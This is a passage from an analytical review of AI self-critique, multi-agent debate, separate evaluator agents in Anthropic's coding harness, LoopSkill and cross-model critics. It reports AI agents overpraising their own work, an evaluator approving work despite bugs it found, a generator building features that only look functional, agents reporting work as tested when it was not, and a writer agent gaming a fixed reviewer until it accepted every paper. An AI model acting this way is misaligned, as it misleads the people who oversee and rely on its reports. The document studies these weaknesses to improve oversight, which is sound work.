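If the conversation history made the reviewer miss particular errors, the mixed pairs should overlap less than pairs of the same kind. Instead, their overlap falls between those of the two same-kind pairings. Pairing a work-only review with one from a different model lowered the overlap to between 37% and 46%, so the measure can detect a change of reviewer.

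This is only weak evidence against Brilliant's argument, because the conversations in Song's experiment never contained the reasoning behind the planted errors. Khullar's code experiments are a fairer test in that respect, and models in those experiments judged their own patches better in a fresh context.

### Combining a fresh session with an attack prompt

Song's first-pass reviewers received a fairly balanced prompt that asked them to verify the work and report any errors, and listed five things to check. Brilliant recommends a fresh context and explicit instructions to be critical, because a neutral request tends to produce a polite mix of praise and criticism regardless of the work's quality. In Brilliant's informal trials, models invented strengths for poor manuscripts. But critics also began to invent faults after repeated rounds of revision, so a harsher prompt may replace one kind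 of error with another.

*OpenCodeReview*, a system for reviewing code changes, combines both ideas. One agent explores the project and drafts comments. A second step, which sees the code change but not the first agent's exploration, then tries to prove those comments wrong. Disproving a comment removes a false alarm, and the developers report that this step improves precision while preserving recall.

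The design doesn't show whether the instruction or the restricted view produces the improvement, because it uses both together. The system's main result, a score of 25.1% on a version of F1 compared with 11.6% for Claude Code using the same model, doesn't show this either, because it measures the whole system.

Separating the two effects would require testing both prompts in both kinds of session, using real mistakes by the author model. It would also require some works without errors, to measure how often an attack prompt leads the critic to invent errors. The closest thing to an attack prompt in Song's original experiment was the suggestion in the second self-review that something might have been missed. That condition had the lowest precision of the four, but Song didn't try the same wording in a fresh session.

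## Copies of one model arguing with each other

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question and then respond to one another, so each copy can be both an author and a critic. Two papers from May 2023 proposed versions of this method that differ mainly in whether any copy has to disagree.

### Copies that read each other's answers

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues first had each copy answer alone. They then gave each copy the others' answers and asked it to use them as additional information to update its own. They usually ran three copies for two rounds. Their prompts didn't tell the copies to look for faults.

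In one problem, the copies had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy arrived at 225 by trial and error, while another correctly calculated 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy fixed its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It switched to 595 only after another exchange.

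With ChatGPT, debate solved 85 of 100 GSM8K problems. A single answer solved 77, self-critique 75, and a majority vote among three copies 81. The standard errors are about four points, so debate's lead over the vote could easily be due to chance. The lead was much larger on arithmetic expressions with six numbers, where debate scored 81.8% and the vote 69.0%.

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%, while self-critique lowered it to 57.7%. Du and colleagues left out the majority vote here because they considered the answers hard to compare. That makes sense for the biographies they also tested, but MMLU is multiple choice, so they could have counted votes.

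The copies nearly always ended up agreeing, though sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then confidently affirmed. Du and colleagues found the copies rather agreeable and suspect that this came from how the model was trained. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### A debater who has to disagree

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) designed their version of debate to fix a weakness of self-critique that they call degeneration of thought. They argue that once a model is confident in an answer, it can't come up with new ideas by reflecting on that answer, even if the answer is wrong. They suggest that the causes are biases from training, resistance to change and a lack of outside feedback.

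In this procedure, one debater gives an answer, and the other is told to disagree and give its own answer and reasons. The debaters take turns and can see the whole debate so far. After each round, a judge, also a language model, decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If the judge has found none after three rounds, it picks an answer from the transcript.

In one question, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down it at 3 m/s, and the debaters have to find her average speed. The first debater averaged the two speeds and answered 2 m/s. The second objected that the distance was unknown, although the distance cancels out. The objection still led both debaters to divide total distance by total time, and the second reached the correct answer of 1.5 m/s.

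To test for degeneration of thought, Liang and colleagues ran debate and self-reflection for five rounds and checked by hand how often each round contradicted the previous one, which seldom happened in self-reflection. In a Chinese-to-English translation task, they also scored how much the wording changed between the first and second versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Self-reflection scored 19.3 and debate 49.7. Debate also produced fewer translations that violated common sense, 24.8% compared with 29.0% for self-reflection.

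The first two measures partly reflect the instructions. A debater told to disagree will disagree more, whether or not the model would otherwise have been stuck. The self-reflecting model could also stop as soon as it judged its translation satisfactory. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an instruction to find problems made GPT-3.5 change its answers far too readily. Degeneration of thought therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt rather than being a fixed limit of self-critique.

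The accuracy results are better evidence for debate. On 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a direct answer, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. Debate generated only 2.46 times as much text as a single step-by-step answer, so its higher score didn't come from a huge number of attempts. However, Liang and colleagues say they ran their experiments at a temperature of zero. If that includes the majority vote, the sampled answers would have been nearly identical, and voting would have had little chance to improve on a single answer.

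These questions also suit a contrarian critic, because the first answer is usually wrong. By the formula for revision, a model that starts at 26% accuracy benefits whenever *f*/*b* exceeds about 0.35, so debate can help even if it is twice as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

The judge also somewhat favoured the second debater, which argued against the first. It chose the second over the first by 104 to 87 with GPT-3.5 in all three roles, and by 124 to 67 with GPT-4. Liang and colleagues think this preference helped because the first debater tends to make mistakes on hard tasks. On easier tasks, it could lead the judge to reject right answers.

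### How much disagreement is useful

Liang and colleagues tried four levels of disagreement, from agreeing on every point to disagreeing on every point. A modest level worked best for translation. Debaters told to disagree on every point disagreed 98.8% of the time but produced worse translations than those at the modest level, perhaps because they were arguing to win.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several debate systems with other methods on seven datasets, mostly using GPT-3.5. They found that debate didn't reliably beat voting. Liang's system did worst on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Averaged over all the datasets, its final answers were less accurate than the first debater's initial answers, because the second debater objected even when those answers were right.

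Smit and colleagues then told the second debater to agree with the other side a given percentage of the time. At 90%, Liang's system went from the worst method on MedQA to the best, ahead of voting. Du's method also improved with more agreement, but a third system hardly changed. The comparison somewhat overstates how well Liang's system performs, since the researchers chose the 90% setting using 376 questions from MedQA. The same setting worked well with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral, an open model.

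On a version of Liang's arithmetic questions, the pattern reversed, and more disagreement helped. The formula would predict this for questions where the first answer is usually wrong. But the test had only 50 questions, each with two suggested answers, and most methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

It is therefore hard to choose an attack prompt without knowing how often the author model is wrong. The best setting on MedQA barely resembles a debate, since the prompt instructs the critic to agree 90% of the time.

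### The same number of answers without a debate

Debate produces more answers than a single attempt, and extra answers can raise accuracy even if nobody criticises anything. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times independently, and a program takes the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this with Du's debate using the same prompts and the same version of GPT-3.5, but on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of 100. The accuracies, in percent, were:

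| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate among three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 (single answer) | not applicable |
| 3 | 82.5 | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

With nine responses each, the vote solved about 69 more problems than the debate. The comparison does not equalise the amount of text. Debaters also have to read each other's answers, so their nine responses take more compute.

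If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, extra attempts raise the chance that more than half of its answers are right, to about 65% with three attempts and 73% with nine. Wrong answers are usually scattered over several values, so the right answer can also win with less than half of the votes.

Debate also starts with three independent answers, and a vote on three answers gains 5.8 points over a single answer. Debate with six responses gains 6.5, so reading each other's work and answering again added at most about 0.7 points. Another round added nothing. Adding three more independent answers to the vote would have gained 2.8 points. The debaters' later answers probably add less because the copies have read the same material, and a persuasive mistake can spread among them.

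Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is closer to a vote than to criticism, except that the models choose the consensus answer themselves instead of a program counting the answers. Their evidence comes from one old model and one benchmark, whose numerical answers are easy to count.

### Equal-cost tests from 2026

More recent comparisons mostly agree with Huang. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested small models, with three agents debating for three rounds. Debate scored higher than a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonSenseQA. It had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers on GSM8K and MMLU, and scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on CommonSenseQA.

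Nearly all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat up to five.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with voting across 980 combinations of settings, with equal token budgets. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Voting had the largest advantage when the budget was small, because debaters spend part of it reading one another's answers. The gap nearly vanished with a large budget, so choosing debate would probably make little difference to a developer with plenty of computation.

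*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) is slightly more favourable to debate. With open-weight models, debate beat voting by a small margin on average, winning on many questions and losing on many others. Debate would be more valuable if a system could tell in advance which questions need it, but the paper's method, which used three initial votes, didn't reliably find them.

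*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among copies of the same model with self-correction, in which a model revised its answer without seeing anyone else's. On MMLU-Hard, self-correction matched or beat debate for all three models tested. The paper attributes debate's gains to repeated revision, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's finding that repeated self-review lowers accuracy. However, it measured those gains against a single answer, so some of them may again come from having more answers.

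At least two of these four papers used small or open-weight models, so they are much better evidence against debate in general than about the largest models of 2026, which may write more useful criticism.

### Hiding whose answer is whose

Debate may add so little partly because copies respond to the source of an answer as well as its content. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate* with five models, using five copies of one model at a time. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one peer's answer. When the two differed, the researchers measured how often the copy switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy).

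They model the gap between these two rates as:

conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own) + (weight on the peer's label − weight on its own)] / total belief

The belief terms describe how plausible the copy already found each answer, and the weights describe how much the labels "yours" and "other agent's" add. Because all the copies are the same model, the better answer is as likely to come from one copy as from another. Over many questions, the difference in belief should average to zero, so a persistent gap suggests that the labels are having an effect.

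Choi and colleagues then removed the labels and presented both answers simply as opinions from agents. The gaps on MMLU's professional medicine questions were:

| Model | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 |

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. Labels made the copies more likely to adopt the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks.

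This is the opposite of self-attribution bias, and it also differs from Khullar's result, where stating the author barely changed the ratings. The wording of the debate prompt may explain part of the difference. In the labelled version, Choi and colleagues showed the copy its own opinion, then the other agents' opinions, and asked it to "consider these agents' opinions" and update its response. That could easily read as a request to consider only the other agents' opinions. Without labels, the same request also covers the copy's own opinion.

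Removing the labels didn't always eliminate the gap. Llama went from favouring the peer's answer to favouring its own by about as much. It is unlikely to have recognised its own answer by style, since the same model wrote both. The order may have mattered, because the copy's own answer came first in the printed examples.

Hiding the labels helped copies keep right answers during debate. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it made a copy 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to replace a wrong answer with a peer's right one. In the formula for revision, this lowers *b* much more than *f*. The main results measure these changes of answer, not the accuracy of the final vote, so they don't show that anonymous debate would beat plain voting.

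### What debate can do that a vote can't

A vote can only choose an answer that at least one copy has given. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Debate can produce a new answer. Du and colleagues describe a problem that asks how long a 200 GB download takes if it has to be restarted when it is 40% complete. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Bard, a chatbot from Google, answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT found the correct answer, 160, which neither had given.

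*Beyond Symmetric Agents* suggests that such repairs aren't rare. Debate fixed more answers than it spoiled, and teams of copies overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 63.7% for teams of different models. This supports *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), whose full title calls for embracing "model heterogeneity", meaning debates between different models. But the higher rate of repair doesn't show that debate between different models works better than a vote among them.

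Debate also works when a program can't take a majority vote, as with biographies or code reviews, where no two responses will be identical. In Du's biography experiment, 73.8% of the checked facts were correct after debate, compared with 66.0% for one copy and 68.3% after self-critique. ChatGPT did the checking, so the numbers are rough. Debate also used more responses than either alternative, so a fairer test would give one copy the same number of drafts to combine into a final biography.

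The results against debate mostly concern a narrow range of designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most let every agent read every other agent's full answer and settled the result by a vote. According to the review, researchers adopted this design by convention rather than because they had compared it systematically with others.

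## Anthropic's harness with a separate evaluator agent

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a critic that opens the finished program in a browser and tries to use it, whereas the critics in the debate experiments could only read and write text. His engineering post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, covers one project to get Claude to design better web pages and another to get it to build whole applications without human help. A harness is the software around a model that runs it in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context.

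When Rajasekaran asked agents to evaluate their own work, they confidently praised it, even when a person could easily see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a layout looks generic. Having a separate agent judge the work helped a lot, but he says separation alone doesn't remove the leniency, because the evaluator is still a language model and tends to be generous towards the output of language models. His central claim is that tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical is "far more tractable than making a generator critical of its own work".

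So the main advantage he sees in a separate critic is that it responds better to instructions. This fits Khullar's finding that self-attribution bias mostly disappears in a new conversation, because a reviewer that doesn't favour its own work can still rate all work too highly.

### Grading web pages

Rajasekaran took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. He borrowed only the division of roles. The generator and the evaluator are both Claude, and neither is trained during the process.

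He wrote four grading criteria: design quality (whether the page feels like a coherent whole), originality, craft (spacing, typography and contrast) and functionality. He weighted the first two more heavily because Claude already did well on the others. He also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores so that its judgments would match his taste.

The evaluator used Playwright, a browser-control tool, to navigate each page and take screenshots, then scored the page and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or, if the scores weren't improving, tried a different one. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and lasted up to four hours. In one run, the generator spent nine rounds on a polished but predictable site for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it replaced the site with a 3D gallery that had paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

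The evaluator's scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. He had given the criteria to both agents, and the first versions, made before the evaluator had commented, were already noticeably better than pages Claude made without such prompting. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the generator what he wanted, as in Huang's rerun of Constrained Generation.

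### Planner, generator and evaluator

Rajasekaran used three agents to build whole applications. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. He told it to be ambitious but to leave out technical details, because a mistake in them would spread through everything built afterwards. The generator writes the code in sprints, one feature at a time. The evaluator tests the result.

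Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to check that it works. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract". They communicate through files. The generator then builds the feature and reviews its own work before handing it to the evaluator, so the harness uses both self-critique and a separate critic.

The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and checks the server and the database. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If the work scores below the minimum on any of these, the sprint fails, however high its other scores are, and the generator gets detailed feedback.

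The evaluator sees the specification and the contract, but not the generator's record of how it did the work. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic engineers, explain in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* that the team tried sharing this record and preferred to leave it out. A critic that reads the generator's reasoning can also pick up its mistaken confidence. This observation is informal, but it supports withholding the record while still telling the critic what the work should do. Song's experiment on fresh sessions couldn't test that combination well.

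### Making the evaluator sceptical

According to Rajasekaran, Claude is a poor tester without tuning. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it often missed subtler bugs.

To fix this, he read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgment differed from his, and changed its prompt. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in hard-to-reach features. Prabaker and Wilson describe the same process in their talk and add that early evaluators would find a bug and then defer it instead of requiring a fix.

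Correcting the evaluator takes much more work than adding an attack prompt. The developer has to know what good work looks like and find the specific ways the evaluator goes wrong. A short request to be objective did little in Khullar's code tests, so it isn't surprising that this evaluator needed several rounds of corrections.

Rajasekaran may well be right that a generator is harder to tune, but he doesn't describe what he tried on the generator or how long he spent on it. A fair test would spend equal effort on both prompts. Prabaker's explanation is that people can recognise a bad painting or meal without being able to make a better one. That explains why critique can work, but it applies equally to a model reviewing its own work. A better reason for separation may be that a builder needs a prompt that encourages it to finish ambitious work, while an evaluator's prompt can be mainly about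 finding faults.

The post also doesn't report how often the tuned evaluator raised false alarms. When any low score fails the sprint, an overly harsh evaluator can make the generator rewrite working code.

### The game maker

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes 2D retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The program needed a level editor, an editor for the characters and objects, and a mode for playing the result.

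The single agent's program looked fine at first, but its panels wasted space. When he tried to play a game, the characters appeared but didn't respond to any keys. The code connecting them to the game engine was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

In the harness run, the planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The finished program looked better, had richer editors and let the user ask Claude to generate parts of a game. Most importantly, Rajasekaran could play the game, although his character overlapped with a platform and then got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

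The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. Prabaker and Wilson put the harness's run at about six hours and $200. *anthropic agent harness design*, a blog post that reproduces the cost table, puts the single agent's run at 20 minutes and $9.

Some of the faults the evaluator found by using the program show why this kind of testing matters. It found that the server's web addresses were defined in an order that could break the program in real use, although Prabaker says the code had passed its unit tests, which check small pieces in isolation. It also found a logic error that affected the delete key. Someone reading the code could have caught either fault too.

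### What the comparison can't separate

The broken play mode is a clear failure, regardless of taste. However, the comparison used only one run of each system, and another single-agent run might have produced a working game. Rajasekaran also judged the results himself, knowing which system had made each one, and he had already tuned the evaluator to agree with him.

The larger problem is that, along with a separate evaluator, the harness added a planner, a longer specification, design guidance, agreed tests, repeated feedback and far more computation. The $200 would have paid for about 22 single-agent runs, or could have paid for one agent to keep testing and repairing its program for hours. Without such a comparison, the result shows only that the whole system can beat a cheap single run, not how much of the benefit comes from separating the evaluator.

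*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with everything else unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) does this for planning, the agent's available actions and context management, but not for a reviewer. Rajasekaran started removing parts one at a time after the game-maker run, but his post includes no run with only the evaluator removed.

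*NORA* (2026) comes closer. NORA is an agent that does research with geographic data, and its developers switched off several components in turn. Without a separate evaluator, the system gave its own work higher scores than outside language models did. Removing the evaluator and removing the agent's instructions for spatial analysis were the two changes that reduced quality most.

The result supports Rajasekaran's claim that agents overrate their own work. But when NORA's evaluator was off, the main agent also had to evaluate the work, which filled its context sooner and sometimes corrupted it. Some of the loss in quality could therefore come from overloading one agent. Sending the evaluation to a fresh session with the same instructions would help distinguish the two explanations.

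An evaluator's own scores are also a poor measure of whether the loop is working. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that improves an agent for writing papers together with the agent that reviews them. A fixed reviewer ended up accepting 100% of the writer's papers, but its accuracy on an independent test was only 78.2%. With the full method, which replaces the reviewer as the writer improves, accuracy was 95.0%, with a margin of about ten points. A developer who tunes an evaluator once and lets a generator work against it for many rounds could see scores rise for the same reason. Rajasekaran preferred some of the middle designs, which suggests that his scores had this weakness too. Prabaker and Wilson say that such scores help to track progress within a run but aren't very comparable between products and runs.

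Anthropic has nevertheless put a similar arrangement into Claude Design, a design tool it launched in April 2026. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas examined the tool's instructions and found that it includes a separate verifier agent. But Wilson says the full harness mainly suits new projects, and Prabaker didn't name any internal production tool that the harness had built from start to finish.

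### When the evaluator stops being worth its cost

After the game maker, Rajasekaran tried to make the harness cheaper. He first made radical cuts, but he couldn't match the original performance or tell which parts had mattered. He then began removing one component at a time. Around the same time, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work longer without losing track and was better at finding its own mistakes.

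With the new model, he dropped the sprints and had the evaluator review the application after the build instead of after every sprint. He kept the planner, because without it the generator started building straight away and produced fewer features.

With Opus 4.5, the applications were at the edge of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle more of the same work reliably, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on those parts, but it still helped with the parts that remained difficult. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth using when a task goes beyond what the current model does reliably by itself.

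The formula for revision gives a similar result. Assume that the critic that fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones costs $1 per review. If the author model is right half the time, 1,000 reviews add a net 125 right answers, at $8 each. If it is right 80% of the time, they add only 20, at $50 each. Above about 86%, they make the results worse. These rates are only an illustration, and a better author model may also be a better critic, but it still leaves fewer faults to find.

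Rajasekaran tested the simplified harness by asking for a digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music, that runs in a browser. The costs of the runs he describes were:

| Application | Arrangement | Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | single agent | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker | full harness | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program | simplified harness | Opus 4.6 | about 4 hours | $124 |

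The lower cost of the music program isn't a measured saving, because it was a different task.

The generator worked coherently for over two hours, but the evaluator found serious gaps. Its first review praised the design but noted that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. Its second found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture sound from the microphone. The generator had built features that looked functional but weren't, much as the single agent had with the game maker.

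Giving a critic tools only helps with the faults that those tools can reveal. The finished program could produce a short song from written instructions. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check the controls but not the music, and listeners thought the song was poor.

Anthropic observed the shift between the two models while building software and did not measure a threshold. The model, the sprints and the timing of the reviews all changed at the same time. A single late review may catch less than a review after each sprint, which would make the evaluator seem less useful regardless of the model. Still, the general lesson is plausible, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) similarly says that harnesses as a whole contain assumptions about a model's weaknesses that go out of date. Both Opus models are now old, so the boundary has probably moved further.

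### LoopSkill and the cost of strict review

Rajasekaran's evaluator had hours to work and a large budget. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate reviewer under a tight time limit. The system is meant to stop an agent from calling work "tested" or "reviewed" when the test or review was of a different version. A program called the State Gateway holds the official record of progress and accepts a report only if the identifiers for the task, the assignment, the exact patch and the report all match.

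The reviewer gets its own assignment and a fixed copy of the patch, which it can inspect but not edit. Unlike the reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, it can't overwrite good code directly, though a mistaken objection could still lead the coder to make that code worse. Zhao and colleagues call the reviewer independent only in a procedural sense. They don't claim that its errors are statistically independent of the coder's, and preventing it from editing the patch doesn't make them independent.

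They compared three arrangements on 20 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each had 30 minutes per issue, including any time spent on review. Hidden tests then scored the patches:

| Arrangement | Passed | Scored | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coding agent | 14 | 20 | 70.0% |
| Coding agent and one reviewer | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| Full LoopSkill system | 7 | 19 | 36.8% |

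The first two rows come close to the test missing from Rajasekaran's post, since the second arrangement adds a reviewer without the rest of LoopSkill. The reviewer could return the work at most once. Adding it didn't help here, but the difference is only two or three issues out of 20, depending on how the unscored patch is counted, and could easily be due to chance. With a fixed time limit, a review also leaves less time for writing and testing code, so the experiment can't show whether a reviewer would have helped if it had come with extra time.

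The full LoopSkill system did worse than the simpler arrangement with a reviewer. On the 18 issues where both had a score, the simpler arrangement solved every issue that LoopSkill did, plus four more. Zhao and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory. They had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing some of the outcomes. The agents also had access to memory from earlier sessions, which exposed one of them to a previous solution.

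None of the 19 scored LoopSkill runs completed the whole procedure, though seven of the patches passed the tests. In eight runs, the agents did not produce a report that matched the patch in the required form. Another six runs failed while setting up the task or its identifiers, three got stuck recovering from communication problems, and two broke the system's rules.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and liveness (the ability to finish legitimate work). They measured the loss of liveness but not the gain in safety, because the experiment didn't count how often the system would have accepted a false claim. They propose keeping the strict checks but having ordinary software fill in the identifiers, leaving the models to write and judge the code.

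## A critic built on a different model

Rajasekaran's generator and evaluator were both Claude, so giving the evaluator its own context didn't remove the gaps in knowledge they shared. Such gaps can matter a lot. Tsui's small models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had left uncorrected, even when the mistakes appeared in a user's message.

The main argument for using another company's model as the critic is that it may know different things. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, presents this as good practice. Students who build with Codex ask Claude for a review, and those who build with Claude ask Codex, because a reviewer from the same family as the model that did the work may have the same blind spot. The slides give no measurements.

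Suppose the author model gets 10% of items wrong and the critic misses 30% of those errors. Then 3% of all items contain an undetected error. But if the two models share weaknesses, the critic will do worse on the errors this author makes. If it misses 70% of them, the share of items with an undetected error rises to 7%. A developer who tested the critic on mistakes from other sources could measure a 30% miss rate and not discover that it is much higher for this author's errors.

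Adding critics also helps less when they share weaknesses. A second critic that independently missed 30% of the remaining errors would reduce the 3% to 0.9%. Another copy of the first critic would probably miss many of the same errors.

### How far errors overlap between models

Different models make the same mistakes surprisingly often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Looking only at errors matters because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

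When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Some of the overlap probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

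Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added about 7 points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. According to their regression, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share 13.5 points more of their wrong answers than two average models do, while the difference on the Hugging Face questions is 5 points.

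A developer can't use these rates directly in the calculation above. They describe what happens when both models are wrong, whereas the developer needs to know how often the critic is wrong when the author is. Answering a question is also a different task from reviewing an answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested reviewing more directly. They first defined a measure of similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

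CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For example, two models that each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions would agree by chance with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree with probability 0.75, their CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than they would by chance, and the maximum is 1.

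Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to difficult exam questions were right. The judges approved more answers from models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, because accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

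They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. As people find it harder to check a model's work and rely more on other models to do it, those models may be getting worse at detecting one another's errors.

Both studies found the same trend, but they measured it with multiple-choice questions on models from early 2025 or earlier. The trend may not hold for 2026 models or for errors in long pieces of code.

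### Correcting other models' answers

A critic can correctly say that an answer is wrong and still give a useless explanation. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people examine critiques from an earlier benchmark that scored only the verdict. In 26% of cases, the verdict was right but the critique was poor. In their own benchmark, the critic therefore writes a corrected answer after its critique, and the critique counts as good if that answer is right.

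The benchmark has 2,093 answers to questions from eight datasets, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. About half of the answers are right. Tang and colleagues took right answers from the weakest model that had solved a question, because its reasoning was more likely to include unclear or faulty steps, which makes the answer harder to judge. They took wrong answers from the strongest model that had failed, because its more detailed reasoning gives a critic more to work with. They also had each critic answer the questions itself and then review its own answers with the same critique prompt. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

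| Critic | Its own first answers | After self-critique | After critique of the supplied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy for every model except o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Critiquing the supplied answers seems to have worked much better, raising accuracy from about 50% to between 55% and 66%.

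But much of that contrast comes from how many answers were right to begin with. On GSM8K, the models got 89% to 97% of their own answers right, so self-critique had few errors to fix, while half of the supplied answers were wrong. By the formula for revision, when half the answers are right, a critic improves accuracy if it is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. To improve Qwen2.5-72B's own answers, it has to be about 1.8 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

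Comparing the last column with the first is more informative. Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the supplied answer and solving the problem themselves. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini did better with another answer to work from, and o1-mini's result needs some caution because its first answers were oddly poor in places. It first scored 20.1% on college mathematics, where the other models scored 40% to 46%, and then 44.1% after self-critique. Unreadable first answers may explain part of that jump.

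RealCritic also doesn't cleanly separate the critics from the models that wrote the answers they reviewed. The answers came from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek models, so the Qwen and Llama critics may have been reviewing answers from related models, or even their own. A direct test would give the same wrong answers to a fresh copy of the model that wrote them and to a different model.

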